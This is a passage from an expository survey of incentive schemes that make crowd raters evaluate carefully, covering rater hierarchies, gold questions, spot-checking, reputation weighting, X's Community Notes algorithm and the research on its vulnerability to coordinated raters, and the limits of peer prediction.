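Raters need to know their own level in the tree, but not who is above or below them. Withholding those identities is safer, because raters who know them might get in touch and agree on their answers. Suppose the system tells 10,000 raters only that there is a tree, and all of them rate everything "good". The supervisor checks five of them, so each rater has a 1 in 2,000 chance of having the supervisor as their superior. Anyone who examines the items and reports a bad one will almost certainly disagree with a superior who said "good", so each rater does best by saying "good" too. De Alfaro and colleagues show that this can happen whenever there are more than $2k$ raters, which here means more than ten.

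Raters who know their level can avoid this by reasoning from the top level down. The five at the top know that the supervisor checks them, so they are careful whatever the other raters do. The 25 below can work that out and are careful too, and so on down to the sixth level.

The system has to send each rater only about $\log\log N$ bits, because the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of raters $N$, and the number of bits needed to state a level grows with the logarithm of the number of levels. Three bits can distinguish eight levels, which is enough for 488,280 raters with five tasks each.

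Telling raters much less than this doesn't work in a large enough crowd. Suppose the system tells the 10,000 raters only whether they are in the top three levels or the bottom three. Of the 9,845 in the bottom group, only the 625 on level 4 have a superior from the top group. A rater who knows only that they are in the bottom group therefore has a 94 percent chance of having a superior from the same group, so the whole group could agree to say "good" about everything.

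### Raters of different ability

De Alfaro and colleagues extend the result to crowds in which some raters find accuracy harder than others. They use the fact that raters who don't know their superior's ability can respond only to the average error rate of the people who might be above them. For each rater, they calculate the highest error rate the rater would choose under a superior whose error rate is below $\varepsilon$. If these limits average at most $\varepsilon$ across the crowd, every rater at every level stays below their own limit.

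In the example, suppose that half the raters have the cost function $0.036/e$ and the other, less able half have $0.196/e$, which is more than five times as high at any given $e$. Their limits are 6 and 14 percent, which average 10. The more able raters stay below 6 percent. The less able raters may exceed the 10 percent threshold, but their mistakes don't spread down the tree, because nobody knows who has a less able superior.

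### Numerical ratings

Grades on a numerical scale need a different penalty, since two careful graders rarely give exactly the same number. De Alfaro and colleagues use the squared difference between the two grades, multiplied by a constant $c$. Write $\sigma_u^2$ for the random scatter in the rater's grades and $b_u$ for the rater's bias, meaning how far the grades are too high on average. With $\sigma_w^2$ and $b_w$ for the superior, the expected penalty is

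$$c\big[\sigma_u^2+\sigma_w^2+(b_u-b_w)^2\big].$$

Random error in a superior's ratings makes the rater's penalty larger, but the rater can't control that error, so it doesn't affect how carefully they work. If superiors are unbiased, raters choose the same accuracy at every level of the hierarchy, however erratic their superiors are.

Bias is more harmful because the last term is smallest when the rater has the same bias as the superior. Raters who know that their superior rates a point too high do best to rate a point too high themselves, and the raters below them then have the same reason to do so. The proof for numerical ratings avoids this by assuming that raters don't know their superior's bias and that biases average out to zero. Classmates who all dislike giving low marks would not meet the second assumption.

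The penalties are also weak when most items are of similar quality. De Alfaro and colleagues consider students who each grade five submissions, spending 20 minutes on each. A student who gives five tens without looking saves 100 minutes, worth 1.25 points in their example, but loses points equal to the squared gap in grades on the one shared submission. If the true grades average 9.5, this penalty averages 0.25 plus their variance. Grading is therefore worthwhile only if the variance is more than 1, which requires a fair number of poor submissions with an average that high.

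### Weak points of the tree

Penalties are the most serious practical problem. In the example, the penalty is 62.5, or 12.5 times what careful work costs. A careful rater near the bottom still loses 11.25 to penalties on average, because two people who are each right 90 percent of the time disagree on 18 percent of items. The system must pay this rater at least 16.25 to cover both the expected penalties and the work, and it must then be able to take back 46.25 more than it paid. Few websites can collect money from their users. The system could instead pay 62.5 to everyone who agrees with their superior, but it would then pay about 51 per rater on average for work that costs 5.

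Goel and Faltings object that the tree is unfair, because raters near the top get a more accurate evaluation. The table supports their objection. Raters on the lowest level are almost as accurate as those on level 1 but are penalized twice as often. Raters also know their level in advance, so they know when they have been unlucky.

The same paper points out that honesty in the tree is only a Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. A rater on the sixth level has to believe that everyone on the five levels above has thought the matter through and decided to be careful. De Alfaro and colleagues can reply that the tree has no other kind of equilibrium, which is a good answer if raters are rational. But a rater who doubts the people above has less reason to make an effort.

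The tree also depends on the supervisor being unbiased. If the five raters at the top know of a bias, they have a reason to copy it, and they pass it on to the whole crowd. The tree is unsuited to matters of taste, because it would make 10,000 viewers of a film guess one person's opinion.

Finally, raters must not find out which item they share with their superior. A rater who knows can rate that item carefully and guess the other four. A superior loses nothing by revealing the shared item, so friends on the same branch can easily help one another. The damage extends to the raters below, because the system uses those guesses to judge them.

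### Test items with known answers

Many platforms that pay for ratings hide a few items with known answers, often called gold questions, among each rater's tasks. As long as raters can't recognize them, gold questions make careful work a dominant strategy for anyone who values the reward enough. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research on estimation tasks that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of ratings a person gives. Someone who rates 100 items would get ten gold questions.

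The platform learns nothing about those ten items, which is the usual complaint about the method. A platform with few test items also has to reuse them, and raters begin to spot the repeats and warn each other. De Alfaro and colleagues add that raters can find test items by comparing their task lists for items that everyone has. Students could do this easily if a submission had a memorable flaw, such as a ball that passes through a wall in a game. For homework, the instructor would also need new test items for every assignment, and couldn't choose them from the submissions until students had handed in their work.

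In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study people paid to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and ask what makes a good test question when opinions legitimately differ. They first require that the answer be nearly certain. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a question, a careful rater gives the majority answer 60 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent, so ten such questions hardly distinguish the two. If careful people agree 95 percent of the time, the gap grows from 10 to 45 percentage points.

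Test items must also look like ordinary ones. Surveys often include an instruction such as "choose the second answer" to catch people who aren't reading, but a rater can follow that instruction and still guess on everything else. In an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, Liu and colleagues found that well-chosen test items revealed more about how raters worked than these instructions did.

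They also analyze a contract that pays a bonus to raters who pass a test based on $n$ items. In ordinary statistics, the chance that such a test gives the wrong verdict falls exponentially as $n$ grows. Here, because raters adjust their effort to the test, the contract's shortfall from the ideal shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 10 to 40 test items reduces it by a factor of about 2.5. One intuition is that raters can aim for work that only just passes, where the test is worst at telling good work from bad.

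Goel and Faltings propose giving test items to only a few raters and using those raters' answers to evaluate the rest. Unlike the tree, their method doesn't treat a superior's answer as correct. It estimates how accurate the superior is and allows for that. Suppose a question has two answers and a superior is known to be right 80 percent of the time. A rater with accuracy $a$ agrees with this superior with probability

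$$0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.2+0.6a.$$

If a rater and a superior who is right 80 percent of the time agree on 74 percent of the items they share, the rater's accuracy is 90 percent. With a superior who is right only 60 percent of the time, the same rater would agree on 58 percent of items, and the formula would again give 90 percent. The expected payment depends only on the rater's own accuracy. Guessing earns zero on average, and reporting the opposite of what one sees loses money. Even a superior who always lies is useful, since the system can work out that their answers are usually wrong. The system discards only superiors whose answers carry no information about the items.

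Honesty is then a dominant strategy among strategies that treat all items alike, and raters don't need to know their level. In simulations, giving 30 test items to five raters was enough to start a chain that evaluated 25 more raters, then 125, then 625. In a preliminary study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers paid this way took more time and gave more accurate answers.

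The drawback is that each rater has to share many items with their superior, whereas the tree needs only one. With 30 shared items, chance alone typically puts the estimate of the rater's accuracy off by about 13 percentage points when the superior is right 80 percent of the time, and by about 45 points when the superior is right 60 percent of the time. Payments are fair on average, but a rater with a poor superior may get a payment far above or below the fair amount. Errors in estimating the superior's own accuracy make payments even noisier further down the chain.

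### Choosing which ratings to check

A supervisor can also save work by checking some kinds of ratings more often than others. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies submissions that either pass or fail. Students earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In the paper's example, 80 percent of submissions deserve to pass, students and assistants each judge correctly 90 percent of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of examining a submission.

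The assistant passes 74 percent of submissions in this example, so a student who passes everything without looking does quite well. If the assistant checks all submissions equally often, each needs a 50 percent chance of being checked to make honest work as worthwhile as passing everything. But if the chance depends on the student's grade, it is enough to check 10 percent of passes and 29 percent of fails. A student who always says "pass" then often agrees with the assistant but is seldom checked, and so seldom has a chance to earn anything. A student who always says "fail" is checked more often but usually disagrees with the assistant. If the effort of looking counts as 1, both expect to earn 1.88. Honest students expect to earn 2.88, which is also 1.88 after subtracting their effort, so slightly more frequent checks make honesty the better choice. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because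 a student's reward doesn't depend on what other students report.

With three students per submission, the assistant grades 18 percent of submissions instead of 50 percent, and the average reward per rating falls from 10.25 to 2.88. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that no other scheme with this reward makes honesty a dominant strategy with less work for the assistant. The saving shrinks as more students grade each submission, because at least one of them is more likely to say "fail". With ten students, the assistant grades 23 percent. There is no saving when passes and fails are equally common.

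In the best scheme, when the assistant has graded a submission because one student failed it, the system ignores that grade for about two-thirds of the students who passed it. Rewarding those students every time would make passing everything attractive again. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every available grade for every student increases the assistant's total work.

The advice to check rare grades more often reverses if students keep their reward by default and lose it only when a check goes against them. With a penalty of the same size, the calculation gives checking rates of 29 percent for passes and 10 percent for fails, because a student who passes everything now hopes to avoid a check. The assistant would have to grade about 26 percent of submissions. Instructors are therefore right to check top marks most closely if unchecked students get full credit. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021)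 describes a working peer-grading system that lets instructors target high grades in this way, though it picks submissions at random by default. Assistants also score the students' reviews, not just the grades, so a student who guesses the right grade without justifying it can still lose marks.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how few checks are needed for people to report honestly on themselves. Its main example is a home exam in which students state their own scores, between 0 and 1, and can lie. A teacher can find out a student's real score by retesting them. The example involves only honesty, not effort, because the students already know their scores. The same problem arises when raters say how accurate they are.

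Their solution has a cutoff $\gamma$. Everyone who reports a score at or below the cutoff gets $\gamma$, with no check. The teacher checks a higher report $t$ with probability

$$\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the largest penalty allowed. A student caught lying gets $-\xi$, and everyone else above the cutoff gets the score they reported. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the worst possible grade is zero. The teacher then checks 44 percent of students who report 0.9. A liar who reports 0.9 has a 56 percent chance of getting it, which is worth 0.5 on average. Every other lie above the cutoff is worth the same 0.5, and an honest student gets at least that for certain. If the teacher can go down to −1, it is enough to check 21 percent of those reports.

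The drawback is that weak students get higher grades than they deserve. A lower cutoff reduces this inflation but requires more checks. Meir and colleagues prove that, for a given maximum penalty, no scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy and never punishes an honest student can achieve a better trade-off. With the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, the teacher could check 20 percent of students and inflate the average grade by less than 5 percent of the scale, with no grade below zero. The teacher doesn't need to know the distribution in advance and can instead set each student's cutoff from the other students' reports. With $n$ students, this adds at most $1/n$ to the average inflation.

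The scheme relies on retests that always reveal the true score. If honest students can have a bad day, it would sometimes punish them as liars. Meir and colleagues suggest an alternative based on a proper scoring rule. The teacher checks a student who reports $t$ with probability $t$, gives unchecked students $t+\tfrac14$, and gives checked students $2s-\tfrac34$, where $s$ is the retest score. A student whose true average is $m$ then expects

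$$\tfrac14+2tm-t^2,$$

which is highest when $t=m$. When students' true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher has to check half of them and inflates grades by an average of 0.083. An honest student who does badly in the retest can also end up with a grade as low as −0.75. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if retests are noisy and grades can't go below zero, no scheme does better than a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

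## The case for giving more weight to raters with a good record

A site that can't pay its raters can still offer them influence. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives users points for good contributions and lets those with enough points help moderate. Similarly, a site can give ratings from people with a good record more weight in a consensus score. This gives anyone who cares about the score a reason to rate carefully, at no cost to the site. The site can also judge raters' reliability from ratings it already has, so no supervisor has to check each new batch.

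### Weighting by past error

If raters' errors are independent and average out to zero, the most precise weighted average gives each rater a weight inversely proportional to their average squared error. Suppose one rater is typically off by 5 points on a 100-point scale and another by 10. The first gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average is typically off by 4.5 points. The plain average is typically off by 5.6, which is worse than using the better rater's score alone.

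When ratings are simply "good" or "bad", the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $\psi$ is

$$w=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}.$$

One rater who is right 90 percent of the time then outvotes five who are right 60 percent of the time. A rater who is right only 10 percent of the time gets a negative weight, so the system counts their "good" as "bad".

These weights depend on how often each rater is wrong. Without trusted evaluations, the system can only measure a rater's error against the consensus, which the raters produce. Suppose an item's true quality is 50, four honest raters give it 50, and a fifth gives it 90. The average is 58, so the honest ratings differ from it by 8 and the fifth by 32. Weighting by inverse squared error gives each honest rater 16 times the weight of the fifth and lowers the score to 50.6.

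Now suppose that only two honest raters say 50 and three colluders say 90. The average is 74, so the honest raters are off by 24 and the colluders by only 16. Each colluder gets 2.25 times the weight of an honest rater, which raises the score to about 81. Recalculating the errors and weights from the new score raises it to 88, and further rounds bring it close to 90. The median would protect the score in the first case but not in this one, where it is 90 from the start.

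A longer record solves this only if honest raters determine the consensus on most of the items in it. Even then, a rater can earn trust by rating a hundred items honestly and then use the added weight to promote a dishonest rating.

### Anchoring trust in one known rater

One answer is to start from a rater the system already has reason to trust. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee consider online comments that are either acceptable or abusive. Each rater judges correctly with some fixed probability, which the system doesn't know. The paper shows that identifying a single rater who is right more than half the time is enough.

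The method first compares the comments with one another. For each pair, it counts the raters who gave both the same verdict and subtracts those who gave them different ones. Write $q_s$ for the quality of comment $s$, which is 1 if the comment is acceptable and −1 if it is abusive, and $\psi_i$ for the probability that rater $i$ is right. If everyone rates everything, the expected result for comments $s$ and $t$ is

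$$q_s q_t\sum_i(2\psi_i-1)^2.$$

The result for a pair of comments is positive if they are of the same kind and negative if not. With enough ratings, the results for all the pairs sort the comments into two groups, which the method finds by computing the leading eigenvector of the table of results. This calculation is fast even for large sites.

The ratings alone can't show which group is abusive, because a crowd that usually reports the opposite of the truth can look just like an honest one. The system therefore chooses the labeling that agrees more often with the known rater. To keep the chance of failure below 5 percent, the proof requires at least 55 comments if the known rater is right 90 percent of the time, and 877 if the rater is right 60 percent. In simulations, the method was accurate with much less data than the proof requires.

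The anchor takes much less work than regular checks, but it only decides between two opposite labelings and doesn't protect the system from a large group of colluders. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee allows for some collusion, but the limit on the share of wrong verdicts rises quickly with the number of colluders. If honest raters are right 90 percent of the time, one colluder per hundred honest raters raises this limit by about 9 percentage points.

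Ghosh and colleagues also analyze raters who build up trust to manipulate the verdict on one item. Three such raters with a 95 percent record outvote six honest raters who are right 80 percent of the time. But if the attackers are few compared with the honest raters, the chance of a wrong verdict still falls exponentially as the number of honest raters grows. The logarithm also limits how much weight attackers can gain, since improving a record from 95 to 99 percent increases a rater's weight by only about half.

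The analysis takes each honest rater's accuracy as given, so it explains whom to trust but not why anyone would make an effort. It also assumes that each comment really is either abusive or not, which makes it unsuitable for matters of taste.

### Earning a place in a public ranking

*TrueReview* (de Alfaro and Faella, 2017) proposes a public ranking to motivate reviewers without money. The system is for scientific papers that are already online. Reviewers choose which papers to rate, earn a bonus for each review, and appear on the site's front page if their total is high enough.

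Let $P$ be the average of a paper's earlier ratings, $F$ the average of its later ones and $x$ the reviewer's own rating. The bonus is

$$(P-F)^2\,f\big((x-F)^2\big),$$

where $f$ falls from 1 for a perfect match with later ratings to 0 for the largest possible gap. A reviewer can earn up to 16 for a paper whose average later moves from 4 to 8, but only 0.25 for one that moves from 7.5 to 8. This draws reviewers to papers that the current score misjudges. Once they have chosen a paper, their own rating affects only the second factor, so they do best to predict the later ratings.

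De Alfaro and Faella prove two theorems about honesty. Both assume that reviewers' private estimates of a paper are unbiased (right on average) and uncorrelated with one another. The first theorem covers reviewers who can't see earlier reviews. If all the others report their own estimates, a reviewer who reports anything else expects a lower bonus, so honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium. As in the tree of raters, random error in the comparison ratings widens the expected gap but doesn't change which rating is best.

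In the second theorem, reviewers can read earlier reviews, and being truthful means reporting the best estimate from all the available information. The $n$th reviewer therefore reports the average of $n$ private estimates. If these all have variance $v$ and the reviewer adds an exaggeration $\Delta$, the expected squared gap from the next rating is

$$\frac{v}{n(n+1)}+\frac{\Delta^2}{(n+1)^2}.$$

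A reviewer's expected loss is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero, so truthfulness is again a strict Nash equilibrium. But the incentive to be truthful weakens quickly for later reviewers. Exaggerating by two points adds 1 to the first reviewer's expected loss and only 0.03 to the tenth's, because the next reviewer treats the tenth rating as a summary of ten opinions and largely follows it. If the site averages these blended ratings, early reviewers also have too much influence. With three reviews, the first reviewer's private estimate makes up 61 percent of the average.

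The assumption that reviewers' estimates are unbiased and uncorrelated is strong, because reviewers who are all impressed by a famous laboratory violate both parts. De Alfaro and Faella reply that no system built only on ratings can distinguish good papers from papers that only seem good to everyone. They also acknowledge other equilibria, such as everyone giving the same rating. With a starting score of 0, as in their simulations, and a maximum of 10, the first reviewer of a paper earns 100 if everyone always gives tens, but only about 36 if everyone is honest about a paper that deserves a 6.

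The simulations, which assume honest reviewers, show why the first factor in the bonus matters. When reviewers could see earlier ratings and earned rewards only for accuracy, they chose papers with many reviews, whose scores were easy to predict, and neglected about 700 of the 1,000 papers. After 3,000 reviews, 79 percent of the initial error in the papers' scores remained, compared with 30 percent when reviewers chose papers at random and 8 percent under a well-tuned version of the full bonus. But under that version the correlation between reviewers' competence and their total bonus was only 0.16, so the ranking seems better at directing effort than at identifying the best reviewers.

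### Reputation as a market price

*Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) analyzes systems in which people back their opinions with money. Users trade a contract that later pays an amount tied to an item's quality, such as a web page's advertising revenue per view. The contract's price determines the item's reputation, and users who are willing to risk more money have more influence on it.

A manipulator, such as the page's owner, gains from a better reputation and can buy contracts to push the price up. Other users can pay a cost $c$ to learn about the page's quality and profit from a wrong price. In equilibrium, just enough users pay to make the information worth what it costs. The reputation's typical error is $e^{ac}$ times that of an informed user, where $a$ measures how much users dislike risk. If $ac$ is 0.1, the reputation's error is about 11 percent larger. This error doesn't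 depend on how uncertain users are about the manipulator's motives, because greater uncertainty leads more of them to pay for information.

On average, the manipulator loses money to the other users in the market once the correlation between the price and what informed users can observe exceeds about 0.71. Opening extra accounts doesn't help, because ten small purchases move the price no more than one large purchase of the same total. But the manipulator may still gain overall if a better reputation is worth more elsewhere than the trading loss.

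Yan and Van Roy's market requires a measurable payoff, which many rated items lack. Their model also assumes unlimited borrowing, a single item and a single manipulator. It has no equilibrium without the manipulator, because everyone could then infer from the price what informed users had learned, and nobody would have a reason to pay for the information.

### How Community Notes judges notes and raters

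Community Notes, a very large system run by the social network X, takes raters' records into account. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had rated 1.87 million notes. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

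The core of X's software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's own generosity. The rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, and the note's slant, $f_n$, share a single scale that mostly corresponds to political orientation. The note's helpfulness, $i_n$, is what remains. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for publication are that $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

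The software estimates all these numbers together by minimizing the squared errors of its predictions, plus penalties that pull the estimates toward zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on slant, so the software attributes support to a shared viewpoint when it can. Suppose 20 raters, each with a baseline $\mu+i_u$ of 0.3, all call a note helpful. If ten have a viewpoint of −0.5 and ten have a viewpoint of 0.5, slant can't explain their support, and the note's helpfulness is 0.48. If all 20 have a viewpoint of 0.5, the note gets a slant of 0.65 and a helpfulness of 0.26.

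Community Notes gives agreement between usual opponents more weight than the same number of votes from one side. This makes it harder for a political faction to publish a note by sheer numbers, but it can also mean that too few notes are published on polarizing topics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025) finds such a shortage, compared with other topics, for four elections in the US, the UK, France and Germany.

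Raters also build a record. A 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula as

$$\frac{s-10h}{t},$$

where $t$ is the number of a rater's eligible ratings and $s$ is how many of them matched the note's final status. The number $h$ counts the times the rater called a note helpful that other contributors clearly considered abusive. Raters need at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66, or the software drops their ratings from the second round of scoring. Someone who matched the outcome on 15 of 20 notes has a score of 0.75 and keeps their influence. A single helpful rating for an abusive note would reduce that to 0.25.

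A rating counts toward a rater's record only if it was made within the note's first 48 hours and before its first verdict. This rule is meant to stop people from building a record by copying known results, but raters can still try to guess the verdict. The large majority of notes never receive a verdict, and ratings on them don't count, so judging contested notes carefully does little for a rater's record.

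### What a hostile minority can do

A rater's record depends on verdicts that the raters themselves produce, the same circularity as in the five-rater example. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the effects of this circularity by running X's published software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful.

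When these bad raters were few, the software identified and removed many of them. But once they made up about 12 percent of raters and consistently voted against helpful notes, they blocked every helpful note without coordinating. They had shifted the consensus so far that their own records looked good. A coordinated group that targeted only notes with a particular slant had to make up about 20 percent of raters to block all the helpful ones, and it barely affected other notes. When the honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate based on slant, as few as 5 percent of raters could block 90 percent of the targeted notes.

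Even with no bad raters, over 40 percent of helpful notes went unpublished in most of the simulations. When every simulated rater rated every note, 1.3 percent did, so a lack of ratings probably explains much of the problem. Truong and colleagues generated the ratings with the same model that the software uses. Real raters' opinions don't fit on one scale, so they could cause more errors. On the other hand, 5 percent of X's raters would be more than 50,000 people, who would be hard to coordinate across the whole site.

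Attacking one note takes far fewer accounts. In a test by Laprevotte, one established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five could get only 4 percent of their targets published. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to mark as unhelpful a note that contradicted its claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its helpful status about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. The investigation found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

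Raters can also fake agreement between opponents, because the software infers their viewpoints from their past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by X's own team, estimates that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7 percent of below-median notes over the publication threshold. That figure is for the core model alone. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

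### Changes since late 2025

X responded to these findings by adding a safeguard. The company already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and the software now calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays unpublished. Selvam and colleagues expect this to make attacks much harder, because a group can't count on X asking its members about the note they want to promote. But the safeguard can only block notes, so it doesn't help a good note that a hostile group is trying to suppress.

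Another change is meant to publish notes faster. The penalty on helpfulness acts like about nine extra raters who find the note no better than usual. Even a note with unanimous support from both sides, like the one in the example, needs 12 ratings to reach the threshold. Up to January 2025, X published 8.3 percent of notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. Since November 10, 2025, X has been able to use a second model to publish notes with fewer ratings once the main model has evaluated them.

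Raters also have more notes to judge. AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, and human contributors rate these notes like any others. Meta first used X's algorithm but has since moved away from X's design. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a score that combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus.

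X's two-thirds rule either counts a rater or doesn't. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a more gradual approach that estimates how strongly each rater's verdicts respond to a note's quality. In 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US election, this sensitivity was a stable trait, which supports the premise that past ratings reveal whom to trust. On notes with many ratings, the method matched the standard model's accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. But it still learns only from ratings, so a large enough hostile group could in principle mislead it too.

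Laprevotte would instead use the record of past decisions. His rule publishes a note if, on eight measures, its support is at least as strong as that of five or more notes X has already published, with some further safeguards. Of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have published 105,019, compared with X's 91,670. A typical note that both published would have appeared about an hour earlier under his rule. Adding the rule to X's system would cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 to 5.6 percent, but it would raise the share that five accounts could get published from 4 to 17.7 percent.

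## Whether raters can be paid for agreeing without looking

Supporters of peer prediction think a well-designed payment rule can make careful raters earn the most, even if nobody checks the items. Supporters of trusted evaluations reply that no rule can guarantee this from ratings alone, because raters can agree by basing their ratings on something they all notice at a glance.

### Going by an essay's length

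Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that raters usually know more about an item than the one thing that most peer prediction theory assumes they learn by examining it. A student who glances at an essay can see its length, its formatting and some of its spelling mistakes, and a diner sees a restaurant's decor before tasting the food. Raters can easily see and share such signals, but the signals reveal little about quality.

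The multi-item rule subtracts the rate at which two raters match on different items, so raters who give everything the top mark earn nothing. But suppose half the essays in a class are long, and every student passes the long ones and fails the short ones. Any two students always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different essays. Each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without reading anything, while honest raters in the earlier blender example earned 0.08.

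Everyone grading by length is also an equilibrium. If quality has nothing to do with length, a student who reads the essays while everyone else goes by length will match the others half the time, both on the same essay and on different ones, and so will earn nothing for the extra work.

Reading more carefully can't close the gap, because 0.5 is the highest average payment the rule allows with two grades. Raters reach it only if they always agree and use both grades equally often. Honest readers sometimes disagree, and earn 0.32 if half the essays deserve to pass and each reader is right 90 percent of the time. Adding more grades doesn't help either. The simplest version of Shnayder and colleagues' extension to more than two answers still pays for exact matches, so raters who all follow a cue that sorts essays evenly into five groups earn 0.8.

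Students can earn as much as the honest blender raters even if the cue splits the essays unevenly or they sometimes disagree about it. If they fail only the 5 percent of essays that lack a title, they earn about 0.095, compared with 0.08 for the blender raters. Students who judge by length may disagree about what counts as long, but if they each pass half the essays and agree on 58 percent of all essays, they still earn 0.08.

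Other schemes can also reward raters for agreeing without looking. With a cue that splits the items in half, the square-root rule pays raters who follow the cue 1.41, compared with 1.08 for honest blender raters. In the three-rater version of the Bayesian Truth Serum, raters get the maximum score of 2 if they follow the cue and forecast that everyone else will too.

### What no scheme can guarantee

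Gao and colleagues study schemes that calculate rewards only from raters' reports. They call such a scheme universal if it works for any number of raters from three up and doesn't need to know how likely raters are to see each signal. Suppose that examining an item takes effort, but raters can also see a signal that takes no effort to notice. Gao and colleagues prove that for any universal scheme, there is some situation in which every rater is better off when they all report the effortless signal than when they are all honest.

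The proof starts with any situation in which the scheme makes honesty an equilibrium and adds a signal that takes less effort to observe but follows exactly the same probabilities as the signal from careful evaluation. For the blenders, this could be packaging that 65 percent of buyers find attractive, with two buyers of the same blender agreeing about it 62.5 percent of the time. Ratings of the packaging would then have the same statistical pattern as honest ratings of the blender. The scheme bases payments only on that pattern, so it pays the same for both, and buyers who rate the packaging avoid the effort of trying the blender.

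A weaker version of this result holds even if examining an item takes no effort. In at least one situation, honesty isn't the best equilibrium for everyone.

The theorem shows only that every scheme has bad situations, which may not be common. Raters still do best by being honest if careful examination increases agreement enough to make up for the effort. The organizer of a universal scheme can't tell whether it does. The essay example suggests that it often doesn't, since people who read an essay judge it differently, while people who count its pages get the same number.

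The theorem doesn't cover schemes that use probabilities known in advance, but having those probabilities isn't enough to protect a scheme. Suppose Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method is used with the blender payments scaled up to cover a dollar's worth of effort. Buyers who all based their ratings on a cue that half the blenders had would each earn about $3 more than honest buyers. Kong and colleagues prove a guarantee for their modified version of the method, but it assumes that raters have only one signal per item.

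### Two ways to use trusted evaluations

The theorem need not apply if the organizer can get some trusted evaluations. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using them. In both, a teaching assistant checks each essay with probability $p$, and students are rewarded for agreeing with the assistant. When an essay isn't checked, the mixed scheme rewards students by peer prediction, and the flat scheme gives everyone the same fixed reward.

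The mixed scheme seems better at first, because it makes use of the other students' grades instead of ignoring them. Gao and colleagues prove the opposite for a large class of schemes. To see why, let $H$ be the average reward that a careful student gets from a check, $L$ the most that a student can expect from a check without making an effort, and $c$ the cost of the effort. Under the flat scheme, a student loses nothing by being careful when there is no check, so care is worthwhile if

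$$p(H-L)\ge c.$$

Other students' grades don't appear in this condition, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

Under the mixed scheme, suppose the whole class goes by length. A student who starts reading gains $p(H-L)$ from the checks but gives up the peer payments for agreeing about length. If reading lowers the peer payment by an average of $D$ per unchecked essay, the condition becomes

$$p(H-L)\ge c+(1-p)D.$$

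The rewards from checks now have to compensate raters for their effort and also outweigh the reward for going along with the class. A less demanding aim is to keep the length equilibrium but make honesty pay better. That still takes more checks than the flat scheme if length pays more than honesty without checks.

For example, suppose half the essays deserve to pass, length has nothing to do with quality, and students and assistants are each right 90 percent of the time. Checks and peer comparisons both use the multi-item rule, with payments multiplied by ten, and a payment of 1 makes up for the effort of reading an essay. An honest student then earns 3.2 on average from either. A student who goes by length earns an average of 0 from a check, but 5 from a comparison with a classmate who does the same. The table shows the share of essays that the assistants would have to check, and how that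 changes if the organizer multiplies all the payments by ten again.

| Scheme and aim | Payments × 10 | Payments × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: honesty is a dominant strategy | 31% | 3% |
| Mixed: an honest class earns more than one that goes by length | 56% | 38% |
| Mixed: going by length is no longer an equilibrium | 73% | 62% |

Larger payments greatly reduce the checks needed under the flat scheme, but reduce them much less under the mixed scheme because they also raise the reward for agreeing about length. The organizer could raise only the reward for passing a check, but the peer payments would then matter less and the mixed scheme would become almost the same as the flat one.

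The flat scheme never needs more checks than the mixed one if the peer-prediction rule meets one condition. When effort is free and nobody checks, going by the low-effort signal must be an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honesty. Gao and colleagues show that the rules in twelve papers meet this condition, including every universal scheme they knew of. For the rules that ask raters for forecasts, they assume a scoring rule that treats all grades alike.

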